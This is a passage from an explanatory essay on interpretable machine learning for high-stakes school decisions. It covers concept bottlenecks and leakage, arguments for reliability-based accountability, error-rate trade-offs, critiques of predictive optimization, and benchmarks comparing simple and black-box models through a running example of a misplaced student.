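Swamy and colleagues then showed 56 teachers the predictions for four students in the signal processing course, with explanations from both versions of InterpretCC and two other interpretable networks, NAM and SENN. NAM is an additive model with a small network for each input, and SENN learns its own concepts and explains them with typical examples. The teachers rated the explanations from 1 to 5.

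| | Feature gating | Group routing | SENN | NAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 3.88 | 3.53 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Helps judge whether to trust the model | 3.78 | 3.36 | 3.64 | 3.28 |
| Actionable | 3.77 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 3.08 |
| Complete | 3.67 | 3.10 | 3.76 | 3.18 |
| Concise | 3.68 | 3.72 | 2.82 | 3.13 |
| Overall | 3.78 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.20 |

Teachers preferred feature gating overall, while group routing was barely ahead of SENN and scored lowest for completeness. The researchers had to rework the SENN and NAM explanations heavily for a non-technical audience, and they acknowledge that presentation may have affected the ratings. The study included no post-hoc explanations for comparison, and it measured teachers' opinions but did not test whether they made better decisions.

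### What people can and cannot check

InterpretCC guarantees that an input its selector blanks out cannot enter the network that makes the prediction. However, the selector itself takes in every input, so an excluded input can still influence which others the selector keeps. The guarantee is therefore narrower than Swamy and colleagues' claim that InterpretCC supports saying a case got its prediction "because and only because" it fell into certain categories.

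For example, a classmate might have the same attendance and grades as Leah but live in another neighbourhood. Leah's weights are 0.75 for attendance and 0.25 for grades. If the selector gives the classmate 0.20 and 0.80, the classmate's score is 0.16 + 0.32 = 0.48, just below the cut-off. Both explanations would mention only attendance and grades, even though the scores differ because of the neighbourhood. An appeal panel could check for such omissions by having the district change an unselected input and rerun the whole model to see whether the score changes.

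The experts may also be black boxes. Swamy and colleagues accept this because their explanation shows which inputs or groups the model uses, not what it does with them. Leah's parents would learn that attendance mattered, which would give them a good reason to check the record and find the 12 mistaken absences. Unlike with the additive model, they could not work out the corrected score themselves. MultiModN has a similar limit. People can read the prediction after each step, but the 20 or so numbers in the state have no names. In the published tests, other networks had also already converted the raw data before the first step.

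Such a model is therefore partly decomposable in Lipton's sense. For group routing, how much that helps depends on the groups. A group called "attendance" refers to a record that someone can correct, while "effort" is a researcher's name for a set of click counts. Swamy, Frej and Käser say that InterpretCC meets four of their five needs, and that the fifth, actionability, depends on the inputs people choose.

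### Concept bottlenecks

Another design makes values inside the network represent named concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split a model into two parts. The first predicts concepts that people have labelled in the training data, and the second uses only those concepts to predict the outcome. The models used concepts such as bone spurs to predict the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays, and concepts such as wing colour to identify bird species from photographs. Their accuracy was competitive with ordinary networks, and it improved when people corrected errors in the predicted concepts.

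Suppose a school's engagement software first judges from video whether a student is looking at the screen, writing or talking about the task. It then calculates an engagement score with a formula that starts at 0.10 and adds 0.40 for looking, 0.40 for writing and 0.10 for talking. Leah is working on paper but the camera misses it, so she scores 0.10. Her teacher changes "writing" to yes, and the score becomes 0.50. Nobody can follow how the software detects writing, but anyone who watches the recording can check whether it was right.

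Controls for changing a model's concepts help only if people use them. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants in total. In one, people told two species of sparrow apart. They were right 73% of the time without help, 79% when they saw the model's answer, and 83% when they could also see and change its concepts. Only the last was significantly better than working alone. In the other study, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using vaguer concepts such as "time pressure", and all forms of help worked about equally well. In both studies, about a third of the people who could change the concepts never did.

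### Information that leaks past the concepts

The main objection to concept bottlenecks is that a concept's value can contain information beyond what its name suggests. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that this "leakage" can make the explanation misleading, and that the natural remedies do not fully prevent it.

Leakage usually arises because the first part passes on a graded value instead of a yes or no. In the engagement example, suppose the people who labelled the training videos tended to rate girls as more engaged than boys. The first part might then give 0.95 for girls who are writing and 0.75 for boys who are writing. Both values would count as a correct "yes" for writing, but the formula would give the girls a higher engagement score, and the explanation would attribute the difference to writing.

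The risk of leakage depends on how the two parts are trained. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three procedures. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the first part's predictions. In joint training, both parts learn together, so the first part's concept values can shift to improve the second part's predictions. Independent training leaves the least room for leakage, because the second part never learns to use the difference between concept values of 0.75 and 0.95.

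A stricter remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before passing it on, as in the "hard" bottlenecks that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. This leaves little room for extra information, though *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that some leakage remains. For example, a network could turn borderline cases into a yes when that improves the final prediction.

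Researchers can also test for leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so the labels contain no information about the outcome. If the retrained model still predicts well, information about the outcome must be bypassing the labels. The paper's design showed no sign of leakage in its tests, while an earlier design that does not use human concept labels leaked strongly.

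*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs, and the one that scored near zero did so because it predicts the outcome from the image, not from its concepts. Besides looking for a low leakage score, a school would therefore have to check that correcting a concept changes the result.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that people can rarely list every concept that matters, so a model limited to the listed ones will often predict badly. In a bird-identification test with only 22 concepts, a strict bottleneck was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a model that had 500 extra, unnamed numbers beside the concepts. The second model identified the concepts almost as well.

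Extra information can make correcting the concepts useless, because the model may ignore them and rely on the unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga reduces this problem by penalizing the model during training for wrong answers it gives when supplied with the true concepts. With the penalty, correcting concepts improved the leaky model's accuracy. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for a species were also among the strict model's top five, about the same overlap as between two training runs of the strict model. Without the penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

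This is a good argument for allowing leakage when the aim is to identify birds, but it is less convincing for a decision that a school has to justify. Five hundred small contributions can outweigh five large ones, and the extra 26 points of accuracy came from information that the 22 concepts do not capture. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model also gives only a partial explanation when its concepts are incomplete. That is true of the outcome, but a strict model with yes-or-no concepts calculates its score from those concepts alone, so they account for the whole score even when it is wrong.

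A district could keep the extra accuracy and still disclose how much a finding depends on the unnamed numbers. When the second part of the model is a simple weighted sum, as in Espinosa Zarlenga's model, the district could add up the contributions of the named concepts and the unnamed numbers separately. An appeal panel could then refuse to uphold a finding that depended on the unnamed numbers.

### Use in schools

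None of the papers on MultiModN, InterpretCC and concept bottlenecks reports that a school has used these models to make decisions about students. The education results for MultiModN and InterpretCC come from past records of online courses, whose students differ in many ways from fourteen-year-olds in a classroom. According to Swamy's thesis, neural networks in general have a limited place in everyday teaching because they lack explainability and are therefore not trusted. The privacy rules and scattered data that Borazjani and colleagues describe may be just as important a cause.

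The thesis includes four studies with people: interviews with 26 university professors and 20 learning scientists, and surveys of 56 teachers and 114 university students. In the student survey, a language model rewrote post-hoc explanations of predicted course results, and participants preferred its versions to the originals 89.2% of the time. So even in this research, the work on making explanations easier to understand went back to post-hoc methods.

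Participants in that survey also chose what a student should do next, such as studying more regularly. The researchers then raised the matching inputs in the student's record and reran the prediction model. Predicted performance improved by 13.5% to 20.7%, depending on the explanation method. This gain was only in the model's prediction, because no student had changed how they studied.

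## The case for accountability that does not rest on interpretability

An institution might be able to answer for its decisions even if nobody understands how its model reaches its outputs. A doctor can defend prescribing a drug by citing trials that show it works, without knowing how. Some philosophers think institutions should defend AI models in the same way, by showing that the models are reliable. Other researchers object to basing certain decisions on predictions about individuals at all, and a more interpretable model would not address that objection.

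### Reliability without explanation

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made an influential argument for reliability in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reject London's conclusion but accept that such examples count strongly against banning opaque systems altogether.

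London also points out that a convincing explanation can be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials later disproved this theory. When people know little about causes, London trusts careful testing more than a plausible explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for the lost accuracy.

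One famous case seems to count against London's argument. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. They did die less often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed a bed could have sent them home. London replies that the network correctly predicted the risk of death under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a question nobody had tested it on. Similarly, if a school district had always given tutors to students who failed a course, a model might learn that these students usually graduate, and the district might then withdraw the tutors. London's diagnosis is sound, but someone still has to notice the problem, which is easier with an interpretable model.

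The comparison with medicine also has limits. A patient and a doctor normally want the same result, while Leah and her district may disagree about whether she belongs in the support period. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which citizens' juries were less inclined to favor interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other settings.

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) doubts that a lack of interpretability is the real problem. People usually want interpretability for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and there may be other ways to achieve that, such as comparing error rates between groups. Krishnan also separates the cause of an output from its justification. Tracing a signal through a neural network is like answering "Why did you decide that?" with a description of neurons firing. Leah's absences helped cause her score,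 but the district can justify moving her only if students like her do better in the support period than in advanced mathematics. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing the paper, notes that Krishnan does not claim to have a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

### The standard for human decisions

Counsellors and judges can be hard to understand too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics ask too much of AI because they overestimate how transparent people are. Like Lipton, they point out that people may decide for one reason and give another. Appeal courts rarely overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was credible, even though that view depends partly on impressions nobody can inspect. Listeners may not examine the reasons they are given, either. In one experiment, people were more willing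 to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the person added the uninformative reason "because I have to make copies".

Zerilli and colleagues still want AI decisions to come with the kind of explanations that people give each other. A counsellor might say which facts mattered most and what would have changed the decision, but would not be expected to describe their brain activity as well. Zerilli and colleagues argue that the standard should depend on the stakes, regardless of whether a person or a machine decides. They would accept a stricter standard for AI if it became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

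Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* opposes this argument, which has two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI than from humans. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true, because a school whose counsellors cannot explain their choices has reason to expect more of them too.

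Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations in *Algorithmic and human decision making*. One relevant difference is that an appeal panel can question a counsellor, check the answers against other evidence and recommend discipline if any are false. Another is that a faulty model can repeat one mistake across a whole district. Zerilli and colleagues respond that a supreme court's rulings also affect millions of people. That is true, but supreme courts usually publish reasons that lawyers and later courts can criticise.

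### Tests, records and remedies

A district that cannot explain its model would need other evidence to show an appeal panel. It could start by running the model on its own former students' records and comparing the predictions with the students' actual outcomes. A vendor's results from another state would not be enough. London would approve a model only for the specific use researchers had tested, much as regulators approve a drug for a particular illness. He would also compare the model with existing practice in a trial. In such a trial, a district could randomly choose which schools receive the scores and see whether their graduation rates rose more than those of other schools.

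Once the system is in use, the district can log the data, model version, score and cut-off for each decision, along with who made it and what they did. Leah's parents could find the 12 mistaken absences in such a log, and the district could correct them and rerun the model. This is practical when the model has 40 inputs. If the input is an hour of video, the parents can watch it but will have little idea what to look for.

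Logs can also expose unfairness that is invisible in a single case. Suppose one student loses a place in advanced mathematics after 15 absences, while another keeps one after 18. A counsellor might give a sensible reason for each decision, but an auditor with the whole log can check whether the lenient decisions mostly went to students from wealthier neighbourhoods.

A dishonest district could change the model or the log after a complaint. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, proposed using cryptography to prove that an institution followed its stated procedure. In a school district, this could work as follows:

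1. Before scoring anyone, the district publishes a "commitment" to its model, a string of characters calculated from the model's file and a secret key. The string does not reveal the model, but the district cannot later pass off a different model as the one it committed to.
2. The district publishes a similar commitment to each student's data.
3. With each score, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof. Anyone can use this to verify that the committed model produced the score from the committed data, without seeing either of them.

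Leah's parents would then know that the district had not altered the model to keep her out of the class, but not whether the model was any good. A rule that added 0.10 to every left-handed student's score would pass the same check, and so would a score based on the wrong attendance record.

Independent auditors can examine what the proof does not cover. Zerilli and colleagues distinguish accreditation, such as a certificate obtained before purchase, from performance audits that repeatedly check how well a system does its job. They recommend both for sensitive decisions such as parole. Auditors should be able to choose their own test cases, since a vendor could otherwise select the records on which its product does best.

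Finally, a student needs a remedy when the system is wrong. The panel could order a fresh assessment by a teacher and return Leah to her class. If she had missed ten weeks of mathematics, the district could also pay for tutoring. It could promise this to every student it misplaced, without asking families to prove why the model made the mistake. This rule suits black boxes, because families could rarely prove the cause of an error, and it gives the district a financial reason to reduce errors.

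### What error rates can justify

Suppose a district has 10,000 students, of whom 1,000 will drop out unless someone helps them. Its system finds 700 of them and wrongly flags 1,350 others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will drop out | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Will not drop out | 1,350 | 7,650 | 9,000 |
| Total | 2,050 | 7,950 | 10,000 |

Only about 34% of the flags are right (700 of 2,050). The system is still useful for deciding whom to offer tutoring, because if the district picked 2,050 students at random, it would reach only about 205 of the future dropouts. Fewer than 4% of the students without a flag will drop out.

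Whether the district should act on the flags depends on what it does with them. If each correct flag brings a benefit B and each wrong one does harm H, the policy does more good than harm when

700 × B > 1,350 × H

so B must be at least 1.93 times H. An unnecessary offer of tutoring does little harm, because the student can decline it. Removing someone from advanced mathematics may close off a university course, and 1,350 students would run that risk for nothing. The same error rates can therefore support the first policy and count against the second. They cannot supply B and H, which the district would have to estimate by testing the tutoring or the support period itself.

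The district can also break down the errors by group without opening the model. Suppose 2,000 of the students have recently changed schools.

| | Changed schools | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Will drop out | 400 | 600 |
| Correctly flagged | 340 | 360 |
| Wrongly flagged | 480 | 870 |
| Share of non-dropouts wrongly flagged | 30% | 12% |
| Share of flags that are right | 41% | 29% |

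Among students who would have graduated, those who changed schools are about two and a half times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those who did not. Yet a flag is more often right for students who changed schools. When groups drop out at different rates, an imperfect system generally cannot equalise every such measure between them. The district has to choose which differences it will accept and defend that choice to the panel.

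If Leah is flagged, she cannot learn from these figures whether she is one of the 700 or one of the 1,350. Kieser and colleagues make this point about their hypothetical exam system. A teacher deciding whether to send one student to summer school needs to know how uncertain that student's prediction is, and the average for all flagged students does not show this. They suggest running several kinds of model and having a teacher look more closely when the models disagree, for example when only three out of five flag a student. They also argue that AI should generally not make high-impact decisions when the uncertainty is large, and that people should remain responsible for the final decision.

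This would help with borderline cases, but all five models might flag Leah because they all received the wrong attendance record. A finer breakdown has a similar limit. If 175 of the 250 students with the highest scores will drop out, the dropout rate for that group is 70%, twice the average for all flagged students. But that rate describes the group and does not show whether Leah's file is correct.

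### Objections to relying on past accuracy

A model that worked well last year may do badly in a new setting. Suppose the district takes over some schools where only 5% of students drop out, and the system still finds 70% of future dropouts and wrongly flags 15% of everyone else. Among 10,000 students, it would correctly flag 350 and wrongly flag 1,425, so only about 20% of its flags would be right. The model might also become worse at distinguishing future dropouts from other students, for example if the new schools record absences differently. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* argues that opacity in medical AI is a problem insofar as it undermines the goals of making models work in new settings and helping clinicians and machines decide well together.

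Even if the district tests the model again whenever conditions change, as supporters of the reliability view can propose, it must always rely partly on evidence about earlier students, because a student who starts high school this year will not graduate for about four years. Successful support also distorts the results. If tutoring keeps 70 of the 700 correctly flagged students in school, the records will show 630 correct flags and 1,420 wrong ones, and the share of correct flags will appear to fall from 34% to 31%.

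Reliability also depends on the label a model is trained to predict. Suppose a university trains proctoring software on past findings of misconduct, and its staff used to investigate international students more often than others. The software could match those findings closely and continue the same pattern. More testing against the same records would not reveal the problem. The university would need a better measure of cheating, such as a blind review of a random sample of exams.

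Hatherley and colleagues add that an accurate prediction does not guarantee a good result, because people have to act on it. They cite research in which experts rejected good advice from algorithms, especially algorithms they found opaque. Suppose a black box finds 700 future dropouts but counsellors act on only half of those flags, so 350 students get help. If a simpler model finds 650 and counsellors act on 60% of its flags, 390 students get help. Hatherley and colleagues therefore apply London's phrase to the opposite view, saying that always putting accuracy first could be a lethal prejudice too.

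The objection about appeals is harder to answer with better testing. A panel that hears "the system is right about 34% of flagged students" learns nothing about Leah that she could dispute. She can check her inputs and ask for a new assessment, but she cannot argue that the model gave too much weight to an illness if nobody knows what weight it gave. Krishnan's distinction partly answers this, because the panel needs a justification for the placement, and a teacher may have one that does not depend on the score. For example, the teacher might show that Leah had failed three tests on material the advanced class assumes, which Leah could contest by producing the tests.

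This works when a flag only prompts someone to look into a student's situation, but not when the score is the district's main reason for the decision. In medicine, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every AI system that lacks explainability.

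### Decisions that should not rest on prediction

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, raise a different objection, which applies to readable models as well. By "predictive optimization" they mean using machine learning to produce a rule that predicts individuals' future outcomes, and then making decisions about those individuals on the basis of the predictions. COMPAS is one of their examples. They argue that the practice has recurring flaws that technical changes rarely fix:

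- A prediction does not show what action would help. Leah's score could be correct and the support period useless.
- The outcome in the data may differ from the institution's real goal. A student can graduate on time without having learned much.
- The people in the training data may differ from the people whom the model now scores.
- Many events in people's lives are hard to predict, however much data an institution collects.
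- Errors may fall more heavily on some groups, and adjusting the model may not solve this.
- People often have no effective way to contest the result.
- People change their behaviour to suit the measure. A school might record fewer absences to improve its figures.

A readable model can still have these flaws. The district's original formula adds 0.10 for each change of school, even when the family moved to escape a dangerous home.

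In the 2024 version of their paper, for which they reviewed 387 reports, articles and other sources, Wang and colleagues argue that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms". Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, so evidence about their performance bears directly on the argument. Wang and colleagues would treat any such system as illegitimate by default unless its developer can show how it avoids the flaws they identify. Their argument applies only to predictions of future outcomes, including dropout scores and some admissions systems. It does not cover software that grades an essay or looks for cheating in a recording, because that software judges something that has already happened.

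### Human discretion as the alternative

One reply is that people also make mistakes. If the district abandoned its system, counsellors would choose whom to help, and they might overlook quiet students or favour those whose parents complain. Suppose they chose 2,050 students and reached 400 of the future dropouts. Giving up the model would leave 300 more of these students without help. Several of the flaws on the list, such as pursuing the wrong goal or choosing help that doesn't work, apply to counsellors too.

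This reply is a good reason to compare a model with the people it would replace, but it does not show that the model will do better. It also leaves out policies that involve no prediction about individuals. The district could offer tutoring to everyone who fails a course, or put extra counsellors in the schools with the lowest graduation rates. Perdomo and colleagues' evaluation of Wisconsin's system is evidence on how much individual scores add to that second approach. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, which all four *Against Predictive Optimization* authors co-wrote, proposes studying automated systems as interventions in an institution, by examining the decisions people make with them and the outcomes that follow.

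A rule about failed courses would miss students who are struggling for other reasons and give tutors to some who don't need them. But it responds to something that has already happened. If the school refused Leah a tutor, her parents could settle the matter by showing she had failed a course, and nobody would have to estimate whether she would drop out.

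## How much accuracy simple models give up

In the FICO credit competition, a readable model predicted as well as the black boxes. Researchers have since run similar comparisons on many public datasets. Using a simple model usually reduces accuracy only slightly, but occasionally the loss is very large. The size of the loss is hard to predict without trying both kinds of model on the data in question.

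### Simple models against black boxes

Researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp compared simple models with black boxes on 90 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The simple models were decision trees, logistic regressions and lists of rules with at most seven parts (end points, weights or rules), a cap the researchers based on the same limit on working memory that Wachter and colleagues cite. The black boxes were random forests, neural networks, nonlinear support vector machines, and any trees, regressions or rule lists with more than 50 parts.

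They scored the models mainly by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of real cases the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, the district that found 700 of its 1,000 future dropouts by flagging 2,050 students had a precision of 0.34 and a recall of 0.70, so its F1 was 0.46.

The best black box beat the best simple model on 62 of the 90 datasets, or 69%. Most of the differences were small, though each type of model was far ahead on a few datasets. A popular account of the study, INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, gives nearly the opposite impression by reporting that a simple model could be used "without sacrificing accuracy" on almost 70% of the datasets. That could be true only if small losses are ignored.

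The limit of seven parts probably understates how accurate simple models can be, since it would rule out the additive model with 11 inputs that did well on the FICO data. The researchers also picked the best model of each type by its results on the test data. This overstates the accuracy of both types, perhaps slightly more for the black boxes because there were more of them to choose from.

The accuracy gap between simple and complex models tended to be larger when a straight line, or its equivalent with many inputs, could not separate the two outcomes well, and smaller when more of the data was irrelevant to the outcome. The second pattern fits Semenova and colleagues' argument that noise favours simple models. An analyst can calculate both properties before choosing a model.

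The researchers then trained simple models to imitate the best black box's predictions. On the datasets where the black box was ahead, these imitations were on average more accurate than simple models trained on the real outcomes, possibly because the black box had smoothed out odd cases. Part of the accuracy loss usually blamed on simplicity therefore came from the training method. Rudin's objection to imitations doesn't apply here, because the district would make its decisions with the imitation and could discard the black box.

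### Where the gap becomes large

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) reports results for seven datasets, and the gap varies widely among them. The table compares XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree method, with the better of two simple models, logistic regression and a decision tree. The scores are F1 averaged over the categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

| Task | Better simple model | XGBoost | Gap |
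|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.716 | 0.015 |
| Customers leaving a bank | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.015 |
| Income above a threshold | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.028 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| Car ratings | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.042 |
| Type of forest cover | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.098 |
| Phase of a hand gesture | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.190 |

The accuracy gap is smallest for predicting credit risk and which customers will leave, the tasks most like predicting dropout, and largest for gestures, where the inputs describe movement. A district that scores school records and a company that scores students' posture could therefore disagree about how much accuracy a simple model loses and both be right about their own data.

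Elhadri and colleagues' own model, XNNTab, scored 0.634 on gestures, almost level with XGBoost. It uses a sparse autoencoder to split a neural network's last layer into features, describes each feature with a short rule, and adds up the features to make a prediction. However, the average gesture prediction used 32 features, and the average forest-cover prediction used 115. The rules are also approximate, so someone who added them up by hand would not always get the model's answer. One rule for the income data, about unmarried people with less education and no large capital gains, covered only 76% of the people who strongly activated its feature.

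### Choosing among simple models

The largest recent comparison, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, includes no black-box models, so it cannot measure how much accuracy simple models give up. It compares nine interpretable methods for predicting quantities on 137 datasets and seven for predicting yes-or-no outcomes on 79 datasets. The total of 16 counts some methods twice because they appear in both groups.

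The choice of method mattered for predicting quantities, such as a student's final mark. Explainable boosting machines did best, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula that fits the data. Ordinary linear models were near the bottom. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a student graduates on time, explainable boosting machines were slightly ahead and naive Bayes was clearly behind, but the other methods' results overlapped too much to rank them reliably. The researchers also tried to predict which method would win from properties of the data, such as its size and how well a single input separates the outcomes. They succeeded only for quantities.

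A district predicting dropout should therefore test several simple models before it concludes that they are less accurate. Testing them can take much longer than training one standard tree. The algorithm that searches for the best sparse tree took about 100 times as long, and its trees were much smaller but slightly less accurate.

### KernelICL

A newer kind of black box may widen the gap again. A tabular foundation model is a large network trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. A district could give it the records and outcomes of past students along with Leah's record, and get a prediction without any further training. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, adapted one of these models, TabICL, so that people can read its last step. Their version, KernelICL, calculates a weighted average of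 past outcomes:

score = weight₁ × outcome₁ + weight₂ × outcome₂ + …

In Leah's case, each past student's outcome would be 1 if they did not graduate on time and 0 if they did. The weights add up to 1 and are larger for students whose records the network represents as similar to hers.

Miftachov and colleagues tested the model on 55 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
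| TabICL, averaging 32 versions of each prediction | 83.33% |
| TabICL, one prediction | 83.05% |
| TabICL, given the same extra training as KernelICL | 82.91% |
| KernelICL, most accurate version | 82.88% |
| KernelICL, using only the five most similar cases | 81.28% |
| XGBoost, default settings | 80.99% |
| Random forest, default settings | 80.70% |

KernelICL came within 0.2 percentage points of the accuracy of a single TabICL prediction. The gap was only 0.03 points when both models had the same extra training, which is the fairest test of how much accuracy the readable last step loses.

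But the most accurate version is hard to inspect because it spreads its weights over many past cases. Miftachov and colleagues measure this spread by perplexity, exp(−Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ), which equals 5 when five cases share the weight equally. The most accurate version's perplexity averaged about 29% of the number of past cases. In a district with 2,000 past students, that would be like basing Leah's score on about 580 of them. Using only five cases makes the list short enough to read, but it lowers accuracy by 1.6 points and makes every score a multiple of 0.2.

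Even with five cases, Leah's parents could not check why the network rated those students as similar, because it compares them using 512 unnamed numbers. Privacy rules might also prevent the district from showing them the other students' files. The benchmark shows that a readable last step reduces accuracy only slightly, but it includes no logistic regression, sparse trees or additive models, so it can't establish whether schools need the network behind that step.

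### Accuracy and understanding in education and housing

Most comparisons assume that people understand simple models better. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption and also measured accuracy, using two public datasets. In one, models predicted which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail their final year of high school. In the other, they predicted which of 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, would be for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors would know where to inspect.

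Both times, Bell and colleagues assumed that staff could act on only a quarter of the cases, so they reported accuracy over all cases and precision among the quarter with the highest scores.

| Model | Education: accuracy | Education: precision in top quarter | Housing: accuracy | Housing: precision in top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Random forest | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
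| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Linear regression | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The best simple model was about one percentage point less accurate than the best black box on both datasets. But on the housing data, the gap in the top quarter was seven percentage points. If assessors inspected 1,000 houses from that quarter, XGBoost would be right on about 850 and the decision tree on about 780. On the education data, logistic regression tied with XGBoost. The education scores are all too high because the counts of absences and failed classes included the year the models were predicting, but this helped both kinds of model.

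Bell and colleagues then recruited 168 people who worked in school education and 168 who worked in real estate. Each person used one black box and one interpretable model. For both, they saw a description of the model and a ranking of its inputs by overall importance. For the interpretable model, they also saw a decision tree diagram or a linear regression formula, and some people saw a SHAP chart for the black box. They had to predict the model's output for a particular student or house and name the input that had the most influence on the model's outputs overall.

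People did about equally well with black boxes and interpretable models on both tasks, and they found the interpretable models more confusing. Many people who saw a decision tree assumed that the question at the top, or one at the bottom, was most important, even though the ranking showed otherwise. A district may therefore achieve little by publishing a tree without teaching anyone to read it.

These tasks did not test what Leah's parents need from a readable model. Nobody had to recompute a score or find a wrong entry in a record, and a ranking of inputs would not let them do either. Participants spent only about ten minutes, whereas an appeal panel could spend an afternoon on one case. Bell and colleagues also acknowledge that the second task confused some people, who named the most important input for the particular student or house instead.

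### Predicting lives, dropout and learning

People's lives may be hard to predict with any model. The Fragile Families Challenge, which reported its results in 2020, gave 160 teams thousands of variables about American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict outcomes at age 15, such as the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. Even the best entries predicted poorly and did only slightly better than a four-variable regression, which used three variables about the mother and an earlier measure related to the outcome. The challenge is too old to show what today's models could do with the same data, but it does show that thousands of variables and many strong competitors do not guarantee useful predictions.

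More recent work suggests that the kind of data can matter more than the kind of model for predicting dropout. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (da Silva, Eicher and Longo, 2026) compared 14 models on records from the Open University, a British distance-learning university. The models estimated whether and when students would leave, some of them week by week. If a student's risk of leaving is 2% in the first week, 3% in the second and 5% in the third, the chance of still being enrolled after three weeks is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 90%.

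Among the weekly models, a form of regression had the lowest error, though four others were very close. Among models that used a single summary of the first weeks, a forest of decision trees had the lowest error. The differences were too uncertain to pick a winner in either group. da Silva and colleagues also removed groups of inputs and examined which ones the models relied on. In all the models, students' activity during the course was more informative than their background and previous academic record. A university would therefore probably gain more from using weekly activity data than from replacing its regression with a forest.

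In *Deep Learning for School Dropout Detection*, Almeida, Silva and colleagues (2025) found a larger benefit from a complex model. They linked students with similar records and trained a neural network that combined each student's data with data from the linked students. The best version beat XGBoost by about seven points on F1 averaged over the categories, and by nearly two points on accuracy. Other ways of linking students did not consistently beat XGBoost, so some of the best version's lead may be luck from trying many versions. The study did not include a simple model for comparison. The method also creates a new problem for appeals, because an error in a classmate's attendance record could change Leah's score.

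Knowledge tracing software uses a student's past answers to estimate what they have learned and predict whether their next answer will be right. *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a recurrent network built for this task with the language model Llama 3 8B. The study used about 450,000 answers by nearly 8,000 students on a mathematics platform, and tested the models on students left out of training. The AUC was 0.83 for the dedicated network, 0.69 for Llama without extra training and 0.77 for Llama after nearly 198 hours of training on the students' answers.

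Llama also made updates that a student could reasonably object to, such as lowering its estimate of a skill after a correct answer. The dedicated network was more consistent. It has a little over 100,000 parameters, based on the dimensions that Hooshyar and colleagues give, and Llama has eight billion. A much smaller model can therefore predict better when its design and training suit the task.

This does not mean that language models in general are bad at knowledge tracing. Llama 3 8B is small and old by 2026 standards. The researchers identified each question only by a number and a skill name, so Llama could not use the question's wording, and it had to answer 0 or 1 without working through the problem. The comparison also cannot show how much accuracy a teacher would lose by using a model they could follow. Neither Llama nor the dedicated network is interpretable, and the comparison leaves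 out Bayesian knowledge tracing, an older method that keeps a probability for each skill and updates it with a few readable parameters.

### Where a gain in accuracy comes from

A new system can predict better because its model is more complex, because it learned from more students, or because it uses a new kind of data. Vendors often change all three at once. Suppose a company offers Leah's district a neural network that uses both school records and clicks in learning software, and the district tests every combination (the figures, all AUCs, are invented):

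| | School records | School records and clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Neural network | 0.79 | 0.85 |

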